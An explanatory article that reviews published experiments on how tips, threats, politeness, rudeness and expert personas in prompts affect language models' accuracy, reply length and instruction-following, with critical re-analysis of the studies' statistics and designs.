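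Another programmer asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for stories of exactly 200 characters, so that their length could be checked against a target. Promises of $500 and $100,000 brought 100 stories somewhat closer to the target, while $1,000 made them longer on average and so worse. The programmer also promised world peace, concert tickets and a mother's pride, and threatened fines, unemployment and death. A death threat in capitals did much better than the same threat in lower case. Most of the differences could easily have arisen by chance, and with so many incentives tested, some were bound to look effective.

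In a second experiment, GPT-4 rated news articles written under 100 combinations of promises and threats, including one with neither. No promise or threat stood out. The top-rated article came from a prompt that combined the promise of a proud mother with the threat of losing a job. Both incentives had done badly on the 200-character task. The programmer had expected tips to work and called the results inconclusive.

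These tests all used models from 2023 or early 2024, so there is little evidence about how tips affect current models. The closest newer result is Joshi and colleagues' comparison of praise and threats, which found practically no difference in accuracy. Offers of money might have a different effect, but the older tests give no reason to expect that they would reliably help.

### Threats

Google co-founder Sergey Brin said at a live recording of the *All-In* podcast in May 2025 that all models, not only Google's, tend to do better if users threaten them with physical violence, according to a transcript on The Singju Post. He added that people feel weird about this and so don't discuss it, and that "historically" one would threaten to kidnap the model, as quoted in Windows Central's *I'm going to kidnap you*.

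Brin may have known of unpublished tests at Google, but he gave no numbers and didn't name a model or task. The word "historically" might even mean that the trick applied only to older models. Brin's position makes the claim worth testing, but it isn't enough to establish that the claim is true.

Bennett reports in *Does being rude to AI work?* (2026) that since November 12, 2026, Anthropic has prohibited sustained and needless cruelty toward its models. The rule exempts testing and ordinary frustration, so a single threat in a prompt is unlikely to break it.

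Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, tested a threat on 570 questions from the multiple-choice exam MMLU, running them ten times on each of four models. In the threatening version, they told the model to answer instantly and warned that after a wrong answer "your environment will be wiped and permanently terminated". In the neutral version, they asked for the letter of the correct option.

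| Model | Neutral (% right) | Threat (% right) | Difference in points | Change in reply length with the threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.84 | 88.72 | +0.88 | −3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 86.37 | 86.91 | +0.54 | +1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.12 | 88.56 | −1.56 | +18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 88.25 | 87.02 | −1.23 | +31% |

Both OpenAI models did slightly better with the threat and both Google models did slightly worse, which contradicts Brin's claim about "all models". GPT-4o answered about five more of the 570 questions correctly, and GPT-5-nano about three more. GPT-4o also scored 88.70% with a polite opening, almost the same as with the threat, so its small gain may not be due to the threat of deletion.

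The losses may also be due to chance. Flash-Lite gave identical results on all ten runs, with 503 right answers under the neutral prompt and 496 under threat. Between the neutral and rude prompts, 25 answers were right only with the neutral one, and the totals imply that 8 were right only with the rude one. If the threat also changed whether 33 answers were right, a net loss of seven means that 20 went from right to wrong and 13 from wrong to right. A fair coin tossed 33 times splits at least that unevenly about three times in ten.

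Kumar and Dobariya report significant differences in accuracy for the other three models, but they tested all seven tones together rather than comparing the threat with the neutral prompt. They also treated the ten runs, not the questions, as the sample, so their results give little assurance that the differences would hold for new questions.

The prompts differ in more than the threat. "Answer this instantly" is an instruction to hurry, and the neutral request for a single letter is an instruction to be brief. Both conflict with the standing instruction for every model to show its reasoning step by step. Such instructions can affect results considerably. When Bennett compared polite, neutral and hostile prompts on six models, rudeness appeared to shorten replies, but much of that effect disappeared once the instruction to be brief was separated from the tone. A cleaner test would use prompts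 that are identical except for the sentence about deletion.

Even so, judging a tip or a threat by how much the model writes can be misleading. Flash-Lite wrote nearly a third more when the prompt included a threat, but it got seven more questions wrong.

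## Politeness and rudeness

Some people believe that polite prompts get better answers and others that rude ones do, and researchers have published evidence for both. An early study, from 2024, found that abusive prompts often did worse. A study in October 2025 found that very rude prompts did best, but when the same researchers repeated it four months later, most of the difference disappeared.

### Eight levels of politeness

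Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Respect LLMs?*, wrote eight versions of each prompt, from very polite to abusive, in English, Chinese and Japanese. Native speakers ranked the versions to check the order. The researchers then gave thousands of multiple-choice exam questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and one further model per language. These are some of the English results, on 5,700 questions from MMLU:

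| Level | Opening of the prompt | GPT-3.5 (% right) | GPT-4 (% right) | Llama 2 70B (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | "Could you please answer the question below?" | 60.0 | 75.8 | 55.1 |
| 5 | "Please answer the question down below." | 58.1 | 78.2 | 50.8 |
| 4 | "Answer the question down below." | 57.9 | 79.1 | 51.7 |
| 3 | "You are required to answer the question down below." | 59.4 | 73.9 | 49.0 |
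| 2 | "You answer the question down below." | 57.1 | 76.6 | 51.3 |
| 1 | "Answer these question you scum bag!" | 51.9 | 76.5 | 28.4 |

The abusive prompt scored 8 points below the politest one with GPT-3.5 and almost 27 points below it with Llama. With GPT-4, the abusive prompt scored slightly higher than the politest one. GPT-4's best score, at politeness level 4, was 5.2 points above its worst, at level 3. Neighbouring levels should give similar scores if politeness drives them, so some other feature of the wording probably affects GPT-4's scores more.

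Results differed in the other languages. In Chinese, GPT-3.5 did worst with the abusive prompt and second worst with the most polite one. In Japanese, it did best with the level 2 prompt, a blunt command, and worst with the abusive prompt at level 1.

The prompts also differ in how much they let the model write. The politest one says the model doesn't need to give reasons, the neutral one forbids reasons, and the abusive one adds "you know what will happen if I see any reasons." Yin and colleagues counted a reply as correct if the number of the right option appeared anywhere in it. A model that explains itself could score higher because it can reason before it answers and because a longer reply has more chances to mention the right number. Some of the apparent benefit of politeness may therefore come from allowing longer replies.

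Llama's 28.4% is barely above the 25% that guessing would give. Refusals may explain the low score, since Llama tended to refuse the abusive prompt in a separate task that involved labeling sentences as positive, neutral or negative.

Yin and colleagues also tested the version of Llama 2 that had only been through pretraining. Its score fell from 54.7% with the politest prompt to 51.2% with the abusive one, a much smaller drop than the tuned model's. This fits poorly with the idea that polite prompts work because courteous questions attract better answers in human writing, since the pretrained version should follow the patterns of that writing most closely. The researchers conclude that later training causes most of the sensitivity, which makes sense if models also learn to refuse during that training.

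Besides exam scores, abuse affected the sentence-labelling task, which used pairs of sentences identical except for a word such as "old" or "young". A model that labelled the two differently showed a possible bias. In Chinese, GPT-4 labelled about 10% of the age pairs differently at level 2 and 31% at level 1, where the prompt includes a death threat. Refusing only one sentence of a pair also counted as a difference, so the figures may not measure prejudice alone.

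### "Please" and "I order you"

In a comparison published in March 2025, Meincke and colleagues used the same instruction about the format of the reply in both the "please" and "I order you" prompts, so neither gave the model more room to write.

Switching between the two openings could change GPT-4o's accuracy on a single question by about 60 percentage points in either direction. The twenty largest swings were all at least 22 points. With 100 runs per prompt, the standard error of such a difference is at most about 7 points, so chance can't explain the largest swings.

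It's less clear that courtesy explains the changes on single questions. The question-level results show that GPT-4o is sensitive to wording, but they cover only "please" and "I order you". Switching between two equally neutral openings, such as "Answer this question" and "Here is a question", might change its results on single questions just as much.

Over the whole set, the swings mostly cancelled out. Meincke and colleagues compared "please" with "I order you" at three pass marks on two models, and only one of the six comparisons was significant. At the 51% mark, GPT-4o mini passed 6.6 percentage points more questions with "please" (interval 2.0 to 11.1). This result would remain significant after Holm's correction for six comparisons. At the same mark, the larger GPT-4o passed about 4 points more with "I order you", though the interval just reached zero. Saying "please" because it helped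 one of these models might therefore lower the other's score.

### Fifty questions that favoured rudeness

The best-known evidence that rudeness helps comes from Dobariya and Kumar's *Mind Your Tone* (2025). They had ChatGPT write 50 multiple-choice questions on maths, history and science, and their answers. They then varied the opening of each question to create five levels of politeness. The neutral version had no opening, and the very rude openings included "Hey gofer, figure this out." GPT-4o answered every version ten times.

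In February 2026 the same researchers ran the 50 questions again on GPT-4o, as they report in a follow-up, Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in *Mind Your Tone*:

| Tone | First test (% right) | Repeat, February 2026 (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Very polite | 80.8 | 82.2 |
| Polite | 81.4 | 81.8 |
| Neutral | 82.2 | 80.4 |
| Rude | 82.8 | 80.6 |
| Very rude | 84.8 | 82.6 |

In the first test, accuracy rose with every step towards rudeness, and eight of the ten comparisons between tones were statistically significant. The gap between the rudest and most polite prompts was four percentage points, which is only two questions on a 50-question test.

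The significance tests compared the total scores from ten runs in one tone with those from ten runs in another. Scores hardly varied between runs in the same tone. Every very polite run, for example, scored either 80% or 82%, so even a small gap between tones looked extremely reliable. The gap probably was reliable for those 50 questions, but to support a claim about rudeness in general, the tests would have needed to treat the questions as the sample instead of the runs.

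A rough calculation over questions gives a very different margin. Suppose that two questions flipped outright, from wrong in every very polite run to right in every very rude one, and that nothing else changed. The difference $d_i$ is then 1 for two questions and 0 for the other 48, and their standard deviation is 0.198, or 19.8 points. For a set this small, the usual multiplier is 2.01 instead of 1.96:

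$$4.0 \pm 2.01 \times \frac{19.8}{\sqrt{50}} \approx 4.0 \pm 5.6$$

The interval runs from −1.6 to +9.6 points, so the true effect could be zero. Two flips would go in the same direction by chance about half the time.

Other patterns would give the same average gap with a different margin:

| What might have changed | 95% interval, in points |
|---|---|
| 20 questions were each right in one more run out of ten | +2.6 to +5.4 |
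| Two questions flipped in favour of rudeness | −1.6 to +9.6 |
| Four flipped in favour of rudeness and two against it | −5.9 to +13.9 |

If scores rose slightly on each of many questions, rudeness would have had a real advantage on questions of this kind. The 2025 paper reports scores for whole runs, not single questions, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

The repeat is more informative than any re-analysis. Very rude prompts still scored highest, but only 0.4 points above very polite ones, or a fifth of a question. Neutral prompts fell from the middle to last place. Dobariya and Kumar attribute most of the remaining variation to noise. OpenAI may have changed GPT-4o between the two tests, in which case the first result could have been correct at the time. Even so, advice is of little use if it stops working within months on the same questions and a model of the same name.

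They also gave the 50 questions to three other models. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-nano got at least 97% right in every tone, which left almost no room for an effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 84% with neutral prompts, 90% with very polite ones and 92% with very rude ones. It did better with either kind of opening than with none, but by four questions at most.

### The same openings on more questions

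In December 2025, Cai and colleagues took one very polite and one very rude opening from the first *Mind Your Tone* study and tested them on GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. The models answered 1,446 MMLU questions from three science and three humanities subjects.

The very rude prompt usually did slightly worse than politer ones. In 36 comparisons, it scored lower in 27, higher in 5 and the same in 4. The comparisons aren't independent, because each rude score appears in two of them, but the pattern clearly differs from the one in the 50 questions.

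The largest losses were in philosophy, where GPT-4o mini scored 3.1 points lower with the rude prompt than with the neutral one, and Llama scored 3.2 points lower. GPT-4o mini also scored 2.1 points lower in philosophy when the prompt was very polite. Gemini had no significant differences in any subject.

Cai and colleagues then pooled the three subjects in each field and concluded that the effects of tone became negligible. That is mostly right about the size of the effects, but 3 of the 18 pooled comparisons were still significant, when chance would produce about one. In all three, rude prompts scored lower, by 1.4 to 1.9 points. The clearest result was Llama's loss of 1.9 points on the humanities (interval 0.7 to 3.1), or about 20 of 1,015 questions. Judging by its interval, that result would remain significant after Holm's correction for all 18 comparisons. It is therefore quite believable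 that insulting Llama 4 Scout slightly lowers its scores, but there is little sign of this effect for Gemini.

### When the same models reverse

The 2026 follow-up by Dobariya and Kumar also included 570 MMLU questions, ten from each of 57 subjects. In July 2026, Kumar and Dobariya tested the same four models on 570 questions chosen in the same way. Both papers have a tone labelled "rude" and one labelled "neutral", so their results should be easy to compare:

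| Model | Rude minus neutral, follow-up (points) | Rude minus neutral, July 2026 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.3 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | −2.6 | +0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.8 | −2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +1.6 | −3.0 |

The sign of the difference changed for all four models. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance, but those for the Gemini models are harder to attribute to chance. On Flash-Lite in July, the changed answers split 25 to 8 in favour of the neutral prompt. Thirty-three flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about once in 220 tries.

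The follow-up and the July test used the same tone labels with different prompts. In the follow-up, the rude prompts opened with doubts about the model's ability, such as "I doubt you can even solve this", and the neutral prompt had no opening. In July, the rude opening was an order to answer immediately, and the neutral one was a request for a single letter. Every model in the July test also had a standing instruction to reason step by step. The earlier prompts seem to have asked for only the letter of the answer, as they did with the 50 questions.

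Reasoning may have made most of these models less sensitive to tone. The lowest and highest scores across all seven tones in each test were:

| Model | Follow-up (% right) | July 2026, with reasoning (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.3–81.3 | 87.8–89.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 71.2–82.4 | 86.2–87.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4–90.7 | 87.7–90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60.5–73.0 | 85.3–88.3 |

The range shrank from 11.1 to 0.8 points for GPT-5-nano and from 12.5 to 3.0 points for Flash-Lite. A model has a chance to recover from a distracting opening only if it writes out its working before answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an exception. The new openings may also account for part of the change in all four models.

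Flash-Lite's results in the follow-up are the strongest evidence that tone can lower scores. Its answers were effectively identical in all ten runs, so Dobariya and Kumar compared them question by question. Extravagantly flattering prompts, such as "You are the greatest of inventions humans have ever developed", scored 10.4 points below the neutral prompt, a net loss of 59 questions. Very rude prompts lost 3.9 points, or 22 questions. Both differences remained significant after Holm's correction, while ordinary politeness and ordinary rudeness made no significant difference.

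Part of the drop in score may come from the amount of irrelevant text, since the flattering openings were at least two sentences long and the neutral prompt had none. In July, when all the openings were similar in length and the model could reason, flattery lowered Flash-Lite's score by only 1.4 points.

Dobariya and Kumar suggest that tone switches a model between modes of reasoning. In their view, a harsh prompt may make the model think more deeply, while flattery makes it more likely to agree. They call the idea speculative. It could fit almost any pattern of results, and it doesn't predict which model will react to which tone.

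### Quality scores in three languages

All these tests use questions with fixed answers. Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, studied open-ended replies in English, Hindi and Spanish. They published their 1,500 prompts as a collection called PLUM, which covers two kinds of politeness, two kinds of impoliteness and plain commands. One impolite example is "Seriously? You don't already know how quantum entanglement works? Explain it."

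Five models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered each prompt under three conditions: in a new conversation, after a polite exchange and after an impolite one. A program scored each of the 22,500 replies from 0 to 1 by averaging eight measures, such as grammar, coherence and ease of reading. None of the measures covers factual accuracy, so a fluent but wrong explanation can score well.

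The tone of the prompt made a significant difference only in Spanish, where blunt, challenging prompts scored about 0.07 higher than friendly ones. Mehta and colleagues think this reflects a Spanish preference for direct speech. In Hindi, neither the tone of the prompt nor that of the earlier conversation had a significant effect.

In English, the tone of the earlier conversation mattered more than the tone of the prompt. Replies after a polite exchange scored on average 0.03 (about 5%) higher than replies after an impolite one. According to the paper's summary, polite prompts improved quality by up to 11%, but that figure matches the result for a polite history with one model, Llama 3, which scored 0.639 after a polite exchange and 0.578 after an impolite one.

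The scoring may itself produce some of these differences. One of the eight measures compares the reply with the prompt, and another compares it with the earlier questions in the conversation, so ruder wording could change the scores even if the reply stayed the same. Scoring one fixed set of replies against both polite and rude versions of the questions would show how large this effect is.

### Length and cost

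Tone seems to affect the length of replies more than their accuracy. Kumar and Dobariya's July test found accuracy ranges of 0.8 to 3.0 points across the seven tones, but average length varied much more. Some of the averages, in tokens:

| Model | Polite | Neutral | Rude | Very rude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 277 | 270 | 223 | 261 |
| GPT-5-nano | 1,366 | 1,216 | 1,199 | 1,278 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 939 | 800 | 725 | 798 |
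| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2,195 | 1,222 | 1,652 | 1,822 |

The paper's headline figure is that reply length varied by up to 44.3%. Flash-Lite's neutral replies were that much shorter than its polite ones, which means the polite replies were 80% longer than the neutral ones.

This can't all be credited to tone, because the prompts also give different instructions. The rude opening begins "Do not waste my time or give any extra text", which is both an insult and an instruction to be brief. The very rude one forbids "useless commentary", and the polite one asks the model to evaluate the question carefully. A model that follows these instructions will write less after the rude prompts and more after the polite one, even if tone has no effect on it.

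The instructions, rather than the insults, may have shortened the replies. The very rude prompt opens by asking whether the model is "completely stupid", yet all four models wrote more after it than after the rude one. If insults shortened replies, the worse insult should have shortened them more. Yin and colleagues' summary test has the same weakness. GPT-4 wrote 68 words on average with the politest prompt and 59 with the neutral one, but the politest prompt said that it didn't need to write more than two or three sentences, while the neutral one prohibited writing more than that.

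A proper test would need a polite prompt and a rude one, each with and without a request to be brief. Whatever the result, users can ask politely for a short answer.

Brevity can also affect accuracy. Kumar and Dobariya examined the 25 questions that Flash-Lite got right with the neutral prompt and wrong with the rude one. In about 20 of them, it chose a plausible wrong option, often after a shortcut in its reasoning. One question was about the shape of a thionyl chloride molecule. The model first worked out the same wrong shape under both prompts. It stopped there after the rude prompt, having written 430 tokens, but after the neutral prompt it rechecked the bonds, found a pair of electrons it had missed and reached the right answer in 1,280 tokens.

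Another of the 25 shows a limit of automated marking. A business ethics question offered options such as "1,2,3", but the numbered statements were missing. After the neutral prompt, the model noticed that they were missing, guessed and was marked correct. After the rude prompt, it replied that it couldn't determine the answer, which was marked wrong even though most users would probably prefer that reply.

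Flash-Lite's rude replies were longer on average than its neutral ones, so stopping too early can't be the whole explanation. With GPT-4o, the rude prompt produced the shortest replies and the highest accuracy, though it was only 1.2 points above the lowest.

For one person, the cost of a longer reply is trivial. At a hypothetical price of $2 per million output tokens, the difference in length between Flash-Lite's replies to polite and neutral prompts costs about a fifth of a cent. A company that sends a million such prompts would pay nearly $2,000 more, so it has a reason to test how its standard wording affects reply length. Sending "thank you" as a separate message also costs money, because the model has to write another reply.

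### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

Users have little accuracy to gain by changing how they normally write, unless their prompts are abusive or extravagantly flattering, so they can choose their tone for other reasons. Dobariya and Kumar advised against building rudeness into real products even after their first result favoured it, arguing that demeaning language could make these systems less pleasant and less accessible, and could encourage harmful habits of communication. Mehta and colleagues repeat an earlier warning that rudeness to machines may come to seem normal, especially to children. This worry is plausible, but neither paper tested whether people who insult a chatbot become ruder to each other.

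Anthropic also prohibits sustained and needless cruelty toward its models. The rule exempts testing and ordinary frustration, so a researcher could presumably still repeat the 50-question experiment on Claude, and a user who snaps at it over a broken program is unlikely to break the rule.

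## Telling the model it is an expert

Users who give a model a role, as in "You are a world-class expert in physics", usually hope for a more accurate answer. A role names a field and implies a certain kind of reply, so it gives the model some information about the task, unlike a courtesy or a tip. It could therefore make a reply more like an expert's in style and depth without making it more correct. Tests give fairly good evidence that roles change style and much weaker evidence that they improve accuracy.

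The advice to tell a model it is an expert is older than ChatGPT. Reynolds and McDonell's "masterful French translator" was a role for GPT-3, which needed some sign that a good translation should come next. The idea later reached a much wider public. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) cites a popular Reddit guide from June 2023 that told users to write "Act as a" followed by a role.

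### What developers recommend

Companies that build models use and recommend roles too. *Is "A Helpful Assistant" the Best Role for Large Language Models?* (Zheng, Pei and Jurgens, 2023) notes that ChatGPT's default instructions included "You are a helpful assistant". It also cites Meta's guide to its Llama models as one of many that suggest matching the role to the subject.

Anthropic's advice has become more modest. In November 2025, it still said that giving Claude a role was the most powerful use of the system prompt, and promised "enhanced accuracy" in work such as legal analysis. Its main example was a software contract that capped damages at $500. Without a role, Claude noted the cap and found the agreement fairly standard. When given the role of chief lawyer at a large technology company, it called the cap grossly inadequate and advised against signing.

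The two prompts differ in more than the role. The one with the role also includes a request for a professional opinion and the detail that the software is for the company's core data infrastructure. A $500 cap matters far more if the whole business depends on the software, so that detail alone might have produced the warning. A second example, on company finances, has the same flaw. The prompt that makes Claude a chief financial officer also includes a request to flag concerns and the detail that investors are worried about spending.

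The same month, Anthropic's *Prompt engineering best practices* listed roles among older techniques that newer models need less, and called heavy-handed ones "often unnecessary". It suggested naming the desired perspective instead, for example by asking for an investment portfolio analysis that focuses on risk tolerance and long-term growth. The current guide, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2 and still recommends a role, on the grounds that it focuses Claude's "behavior and tone". Its passage on roles doesn't mention accuracy.

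### Early results pointed both ways

Much of the early enthusiasm came from *ExpertPrompting* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2023). In this method, a model writes a paragraph describing the ideal expert for each request, and that paragraph is placed before the request. GPT-3.5 answered requests with and without the paragraph, and GPT-4 compared 500 pairs of answers in random order. GPT-4 rated the answer written with the paragraph better in 48.5% of pairs and the one written without it better in 23%.

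That margin is far too large to be due to chance, but it may have little to do with the role. The expert answers averaged 138 words and the plain ones 108, and models that judge answers tend to rate longer ones higher. The paragraphs also contained a good deal of information about the subject. For the request "Describe the structure of an atom", the paragraph described a physicist who knew about protons, neutrons, electron shells and the electromagnetic and nuclear forces. The expert answer discussed those forces, which the plain answer left out. A user could have got the same result by asking for a section on forces.

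Xu and colleagues also tried a fixed sentence, much closer to what most users type, that told the model to imagine being an expert in the relevant field. It left the average answer length unchanged at 109 words. In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024), Vaugrante and colleagues tested ExpertPrompting on reasoning questions. Accuracy rose by an average of only 1%, which wasn't significant.

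Other researchers reported large gains in accuracy. For *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (2023), Kong and colleagues tested roles suited to each task. For a puzzle that asks for the last letters of several words, joined together, the model became an excellent teacher explaining that very operation to students. Some of the results:

| Task | Plain prompt (% right) | "Let's think step by step" (% right) | Role-play (% right) |
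|---|---|---|---|
| Last letters | 23.8 | 53.2 | 84.2 |
| Coin flips | 55.2 | 98.8 | 89.4 |
| Tracking objects | 38.7 | 73.5 | 67.7 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 53.5 | 53.9 | 63.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 74.5 | 68.8 | 77.2 |

Asking for steps also brought large gains on the first three tasks, and on two of them it did better than the role. Teachers normally show their working when they explain something, so the role may have helped largely by prompting the model to reason in writing, which current models mostly do anyway. The algebra result fits this explanation less well, because the role added about 10 points there while asking for steps added almost nothing.

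Zheng and colleagues changed their conclusion between two versions of a paper. In 2023 they tested 162 roles, such as lawyer and mother, on three small models and 2,457 MMLU questions. Roles raised scores by at least 20% compared with the question alone. The final version, retitled *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, covered nine models, most from newer families, and 2,410 questions. This time most roles made no significant difference, and some lowered scores.

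Older models may really have benefited from being given a role. But when nearly any role helps that much, even ones unrelated to the question, a problem with the baseline could also explain the gain. For example, models might have given more replies that the marking program couldn't read when they were asked the question without a role.

Matching the role to the subject helped in the final version, so a model told it was a lawyer did better on law questions than one told it was a doctor. The advantage was 0.4 percentage points, or about 10 of the 2,410 questions.

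Zheng and colleagues also found that scores would rise considerably if someone could pick the best role for each question after seeing the results. Some of that gain must come from luck. If a model had a 2% chance of guessing a hard question right under any one role, and the 162 attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 96% of the time. Real attempts are much more alike than that, so luck matters less than in this example. When the researchers trained programs to choose a role in advance, most did barely better than a random choice, and with the Qwen model they did worse.

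In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) compared 162 roles with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". Results varied more between the roles than between the paraphrases for all seven models and all five sets of questions, which suggests that the differences between roles aren't just an effect of changing the wording. Some of the questions were about beliefs and values, where one would expect a role to matter.

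A role can also make a model's answers worse. Kim, Yang and Jung (2024), in *Persona is a Double-edged Sword*, found that role-play prompts lowered Llama 3's reasoning scores on 7 of 12 datasets. They proposed answering each question with and without a role, then having a model choose the better solution. This improved results, but it takes at least twice the work, and choosing between two attempts might help even if neither used a role.

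### Questions with right answers

The 2025 study by Luz de Araujo and colleagues is a much broader test of accuracy. It covers nine open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and 27 tasks in maths, reasoning and factual knowledge, with 21,575 questions in all. The researchers compared a prompt without a role with several kinds of persona:

| Kind of persona | Example |
|---|---|
| Expert in the subject of the task | "You are an expert in biology." |
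| Expert chosen for each question | An expert in history, in ancient history or in Minoan civilization |
| Person with a stated education | Someone with primary school level education |
| Irrelevant detail | "Your favorite color is green." |

Expert personas helped or made no statistically significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. The best result came from Llama 3.1 70B, which improved on 37% of tasks when told it was an expert with a moderately narrow specialism. Gemma 2 27B got worse on 22% of tasks with very narrow expert personas, twice as many as it improved on. Across all the models, the persona of a general expert in the subject gave a small average gain that could be due to chance, while expert personas chosen for each question gave a significant gain.

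Giving the model an irrelevant detail, either a name or a favourite colour, significantly changed results on 14% to 59% of tasks, usually for the worse, and some scores fell by almost 30 points. The measure exaggerates the typical effect because it takes the worst of twelve names or six colours for each task. Chance can't explain a 30-point drop on tasks with at least 200 questions, but the marking program might. It found answers by looking for fixed patterns, and a model given a favourite colour may phrase its reply differently.

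This matters for the elaborate roles that people share online, which often include a name, a biography and a temperament. Telling models to ignore irrelevant details improved robustness only in the largest ones, with 70 billion parameters or more.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert roles reduced accuracy on factual questions. On MMLU, accuracy was 71.6% without a role, 68.0% with the shortest expert description and 66.3% with the longest. It fell in all four groups of subjects. Hu and colleagues suggest that a role shifts the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts. This is a guess, and distraction by the extra text would explain the results equally well, including the larger loss with longer descriptions.

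The two studies differ on whether an expert role is harmless, and it's hard to say why. Hu and colleagues used the ExpertPrompting method to write their roles, while Luz de Araujo and colleagues kept theirs to a single attribute. The length of the role can't fully explain the difference, since even the shortest role in the 2026 study lowered the score by 3.6 points. The studies also used different models, and Hu and colleagues found larger losses in models with more training in following system prompts. Neither study gives a user much reason to expect more correct answers from "You are an expert in biology".

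### Advice, explanations and documents

Multiple-choice questions can't measure some qualities people often want from an expert, such as caution, detail or a sense of what matters most. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026), Xiao, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions on medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the replies from 1 to 5 without being shown which prompt had produced them.

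| Measure | No role | Simple role ("You are an experienced cardiologist") | Detailed role, chosen by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of expertise | 3.638 | 3.823 | 3.923 |
| Clarity | 4.896 | 4.716 | 4.550 |
| Accuracy | 4.054 | 4.052 | 4.005 |
| Average of all six measures | 4.390 | 4.373 | 4.382 |

The simple role increased depth and reduced clarity by almost the same amount, and it didn't change accuracy. The gain and loss nearly cancel out in the average, so anyone who saw only the overall quality score would have concluded that roles do nothing.

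Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the question. For requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain on the stairs, answers scored slightly higher overall with the detailed role than with no role (4.403 against 4.376). For requests for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation, answers scored higher without a role (4.435 against 4.319). The gain on advice is tiny on a five-point scale, and the loss on explanations is about four times as large. It makes sense that someone who wants to understand inflation gains little from an economist's vocabulary. Part of the pattern comes from the design of the test, because Xiao and colleagues wrote the detailed roles to encourage professional terminology.

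Hu and colleagues also found both gains and losses in open-ended replies. They used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions in eight categories, with a model marking each answer out of 10. Long expert descriptions raised scores in writing, role-play, reasoning (by 0.40), science and engineering (0.60) and extracting information from a text (0.65), but lowered them in coding (by 0.65), humanities (0.20) and maths (0.10).

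In one of the writing tasks, the judge rewarded additions that required no further knowledge. The task was to write an email requesting feedback on a financial report. Without a role, the model wrote two plain sentences and got 7. With a writer's role, it added a subject line, a courteous opening and a numbered list of points for the supervisor to consider, and got 9.

In the maths example, by contrast, the role made the answer worse. Without a role, a model correctly calculated a 35/36 probability that two dice total at least 3, because only a double one totals less. When given the role of a mathematician, it wrongly counted nine combinations that total less than 3, and its mark fell from 9 to 1.5. Each category has only ten questions, so one such drop lowers a model's category average by 0.75 points, more than any of the changes listed above. The figures for single categories are therefore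 only a rough guide.

### Ignored instructions and invented details

The newest study, *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026), used real conversations in which users had assigned the model a role and then set a task. The researchers made a second version of each request without the role, and added the same checkable instructions to both, such as using no commas or ending with a particular phrase. Eight models replied to both versions, and a simulated user continued each conversation for up to five rounds.

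| Model | Expert depth out of 5, no role | Expert depth out of 5, with role | Followed all the added instructions, no role (%) | Followed all the added instructions, with role (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3.24 | 4.20 | 84.5 | 55.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.28 | 3.80 | 89.4 | 60.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.45 | 3.83 | 78.4 | 58.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.99 | 2.04 | 89.0 | 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.26 | 3.25 | 74.9 | 58.0 |

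Three smaller Qwen models gained about as much depth as the large one. Llama's gain was too small to be significant, and Claude gained nothing. The expert role also made Claude's documents and plans slightly less complete, while those of the other seven models became more complete.

The Qwen models wrote much longer replies when given a role, which accounts for part of the improvement. Among pairs of replies of similar length, their gain in depth fell from 0.97 to 0.46 points. The scores also depend on the judge, which was itself a Qwen model. On a sample of 200 pairs, all from the largest Qwen model, judges from Qwen, Google and OpenAI found gains of 0.28 to 0.37, while Claude Opus 4.8 found only 0.05. Three human annotators agreed well with the main judge about depth, so the gain is probably real for most of these models, but its size is uncertain.

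A program checked whether each reply met the added instructions, so the drop in compliance doesn't depend on a judge. Compliance fell in all eight models, by 17 to 30 percentage points, and adjusting for length hardly changed the result. The models still got titles and section labels mostly right, but they more often broke rules that apply throughout a reply, such as required words, forbidden words and exact lengths.

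One user asked for a search pattern to find mentions of a thirteenth-month salary in German text, with no commas in the response. Without a role, the model returned only the pattern. When told it was an analyst, it added an introduction, a usage note and examples, all with commas. It mentioned the no-comma rule but applied it only to the pattern.

These results seem to contradict Hu and colleagues, who conclude that roles make models better at following formats, but the two studies measured different things. A model that grades an email may give a higher score for a tidy structure that nobody asked for, while a program that checks for commas measures only compliance. Still, a drop of up to 30 points is surprisingly large for adding a few words, such as "as a data scientist". Repeating the experiment with an equally short phrase that assigns no role would be useful.

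More specific replies also contain more unsupported claims. Ji and colleagues classified 321 such claims from the largest Qwen model's replies when it was given a role. About a third involved statistics, and a quarter involved named people or institutions. The judge didn't check these details against outside sources, so some may be true. The overall increase was small and disappeared after adjusting for reply length, so a role seems to add unsupported claims mainly by making the model write more.

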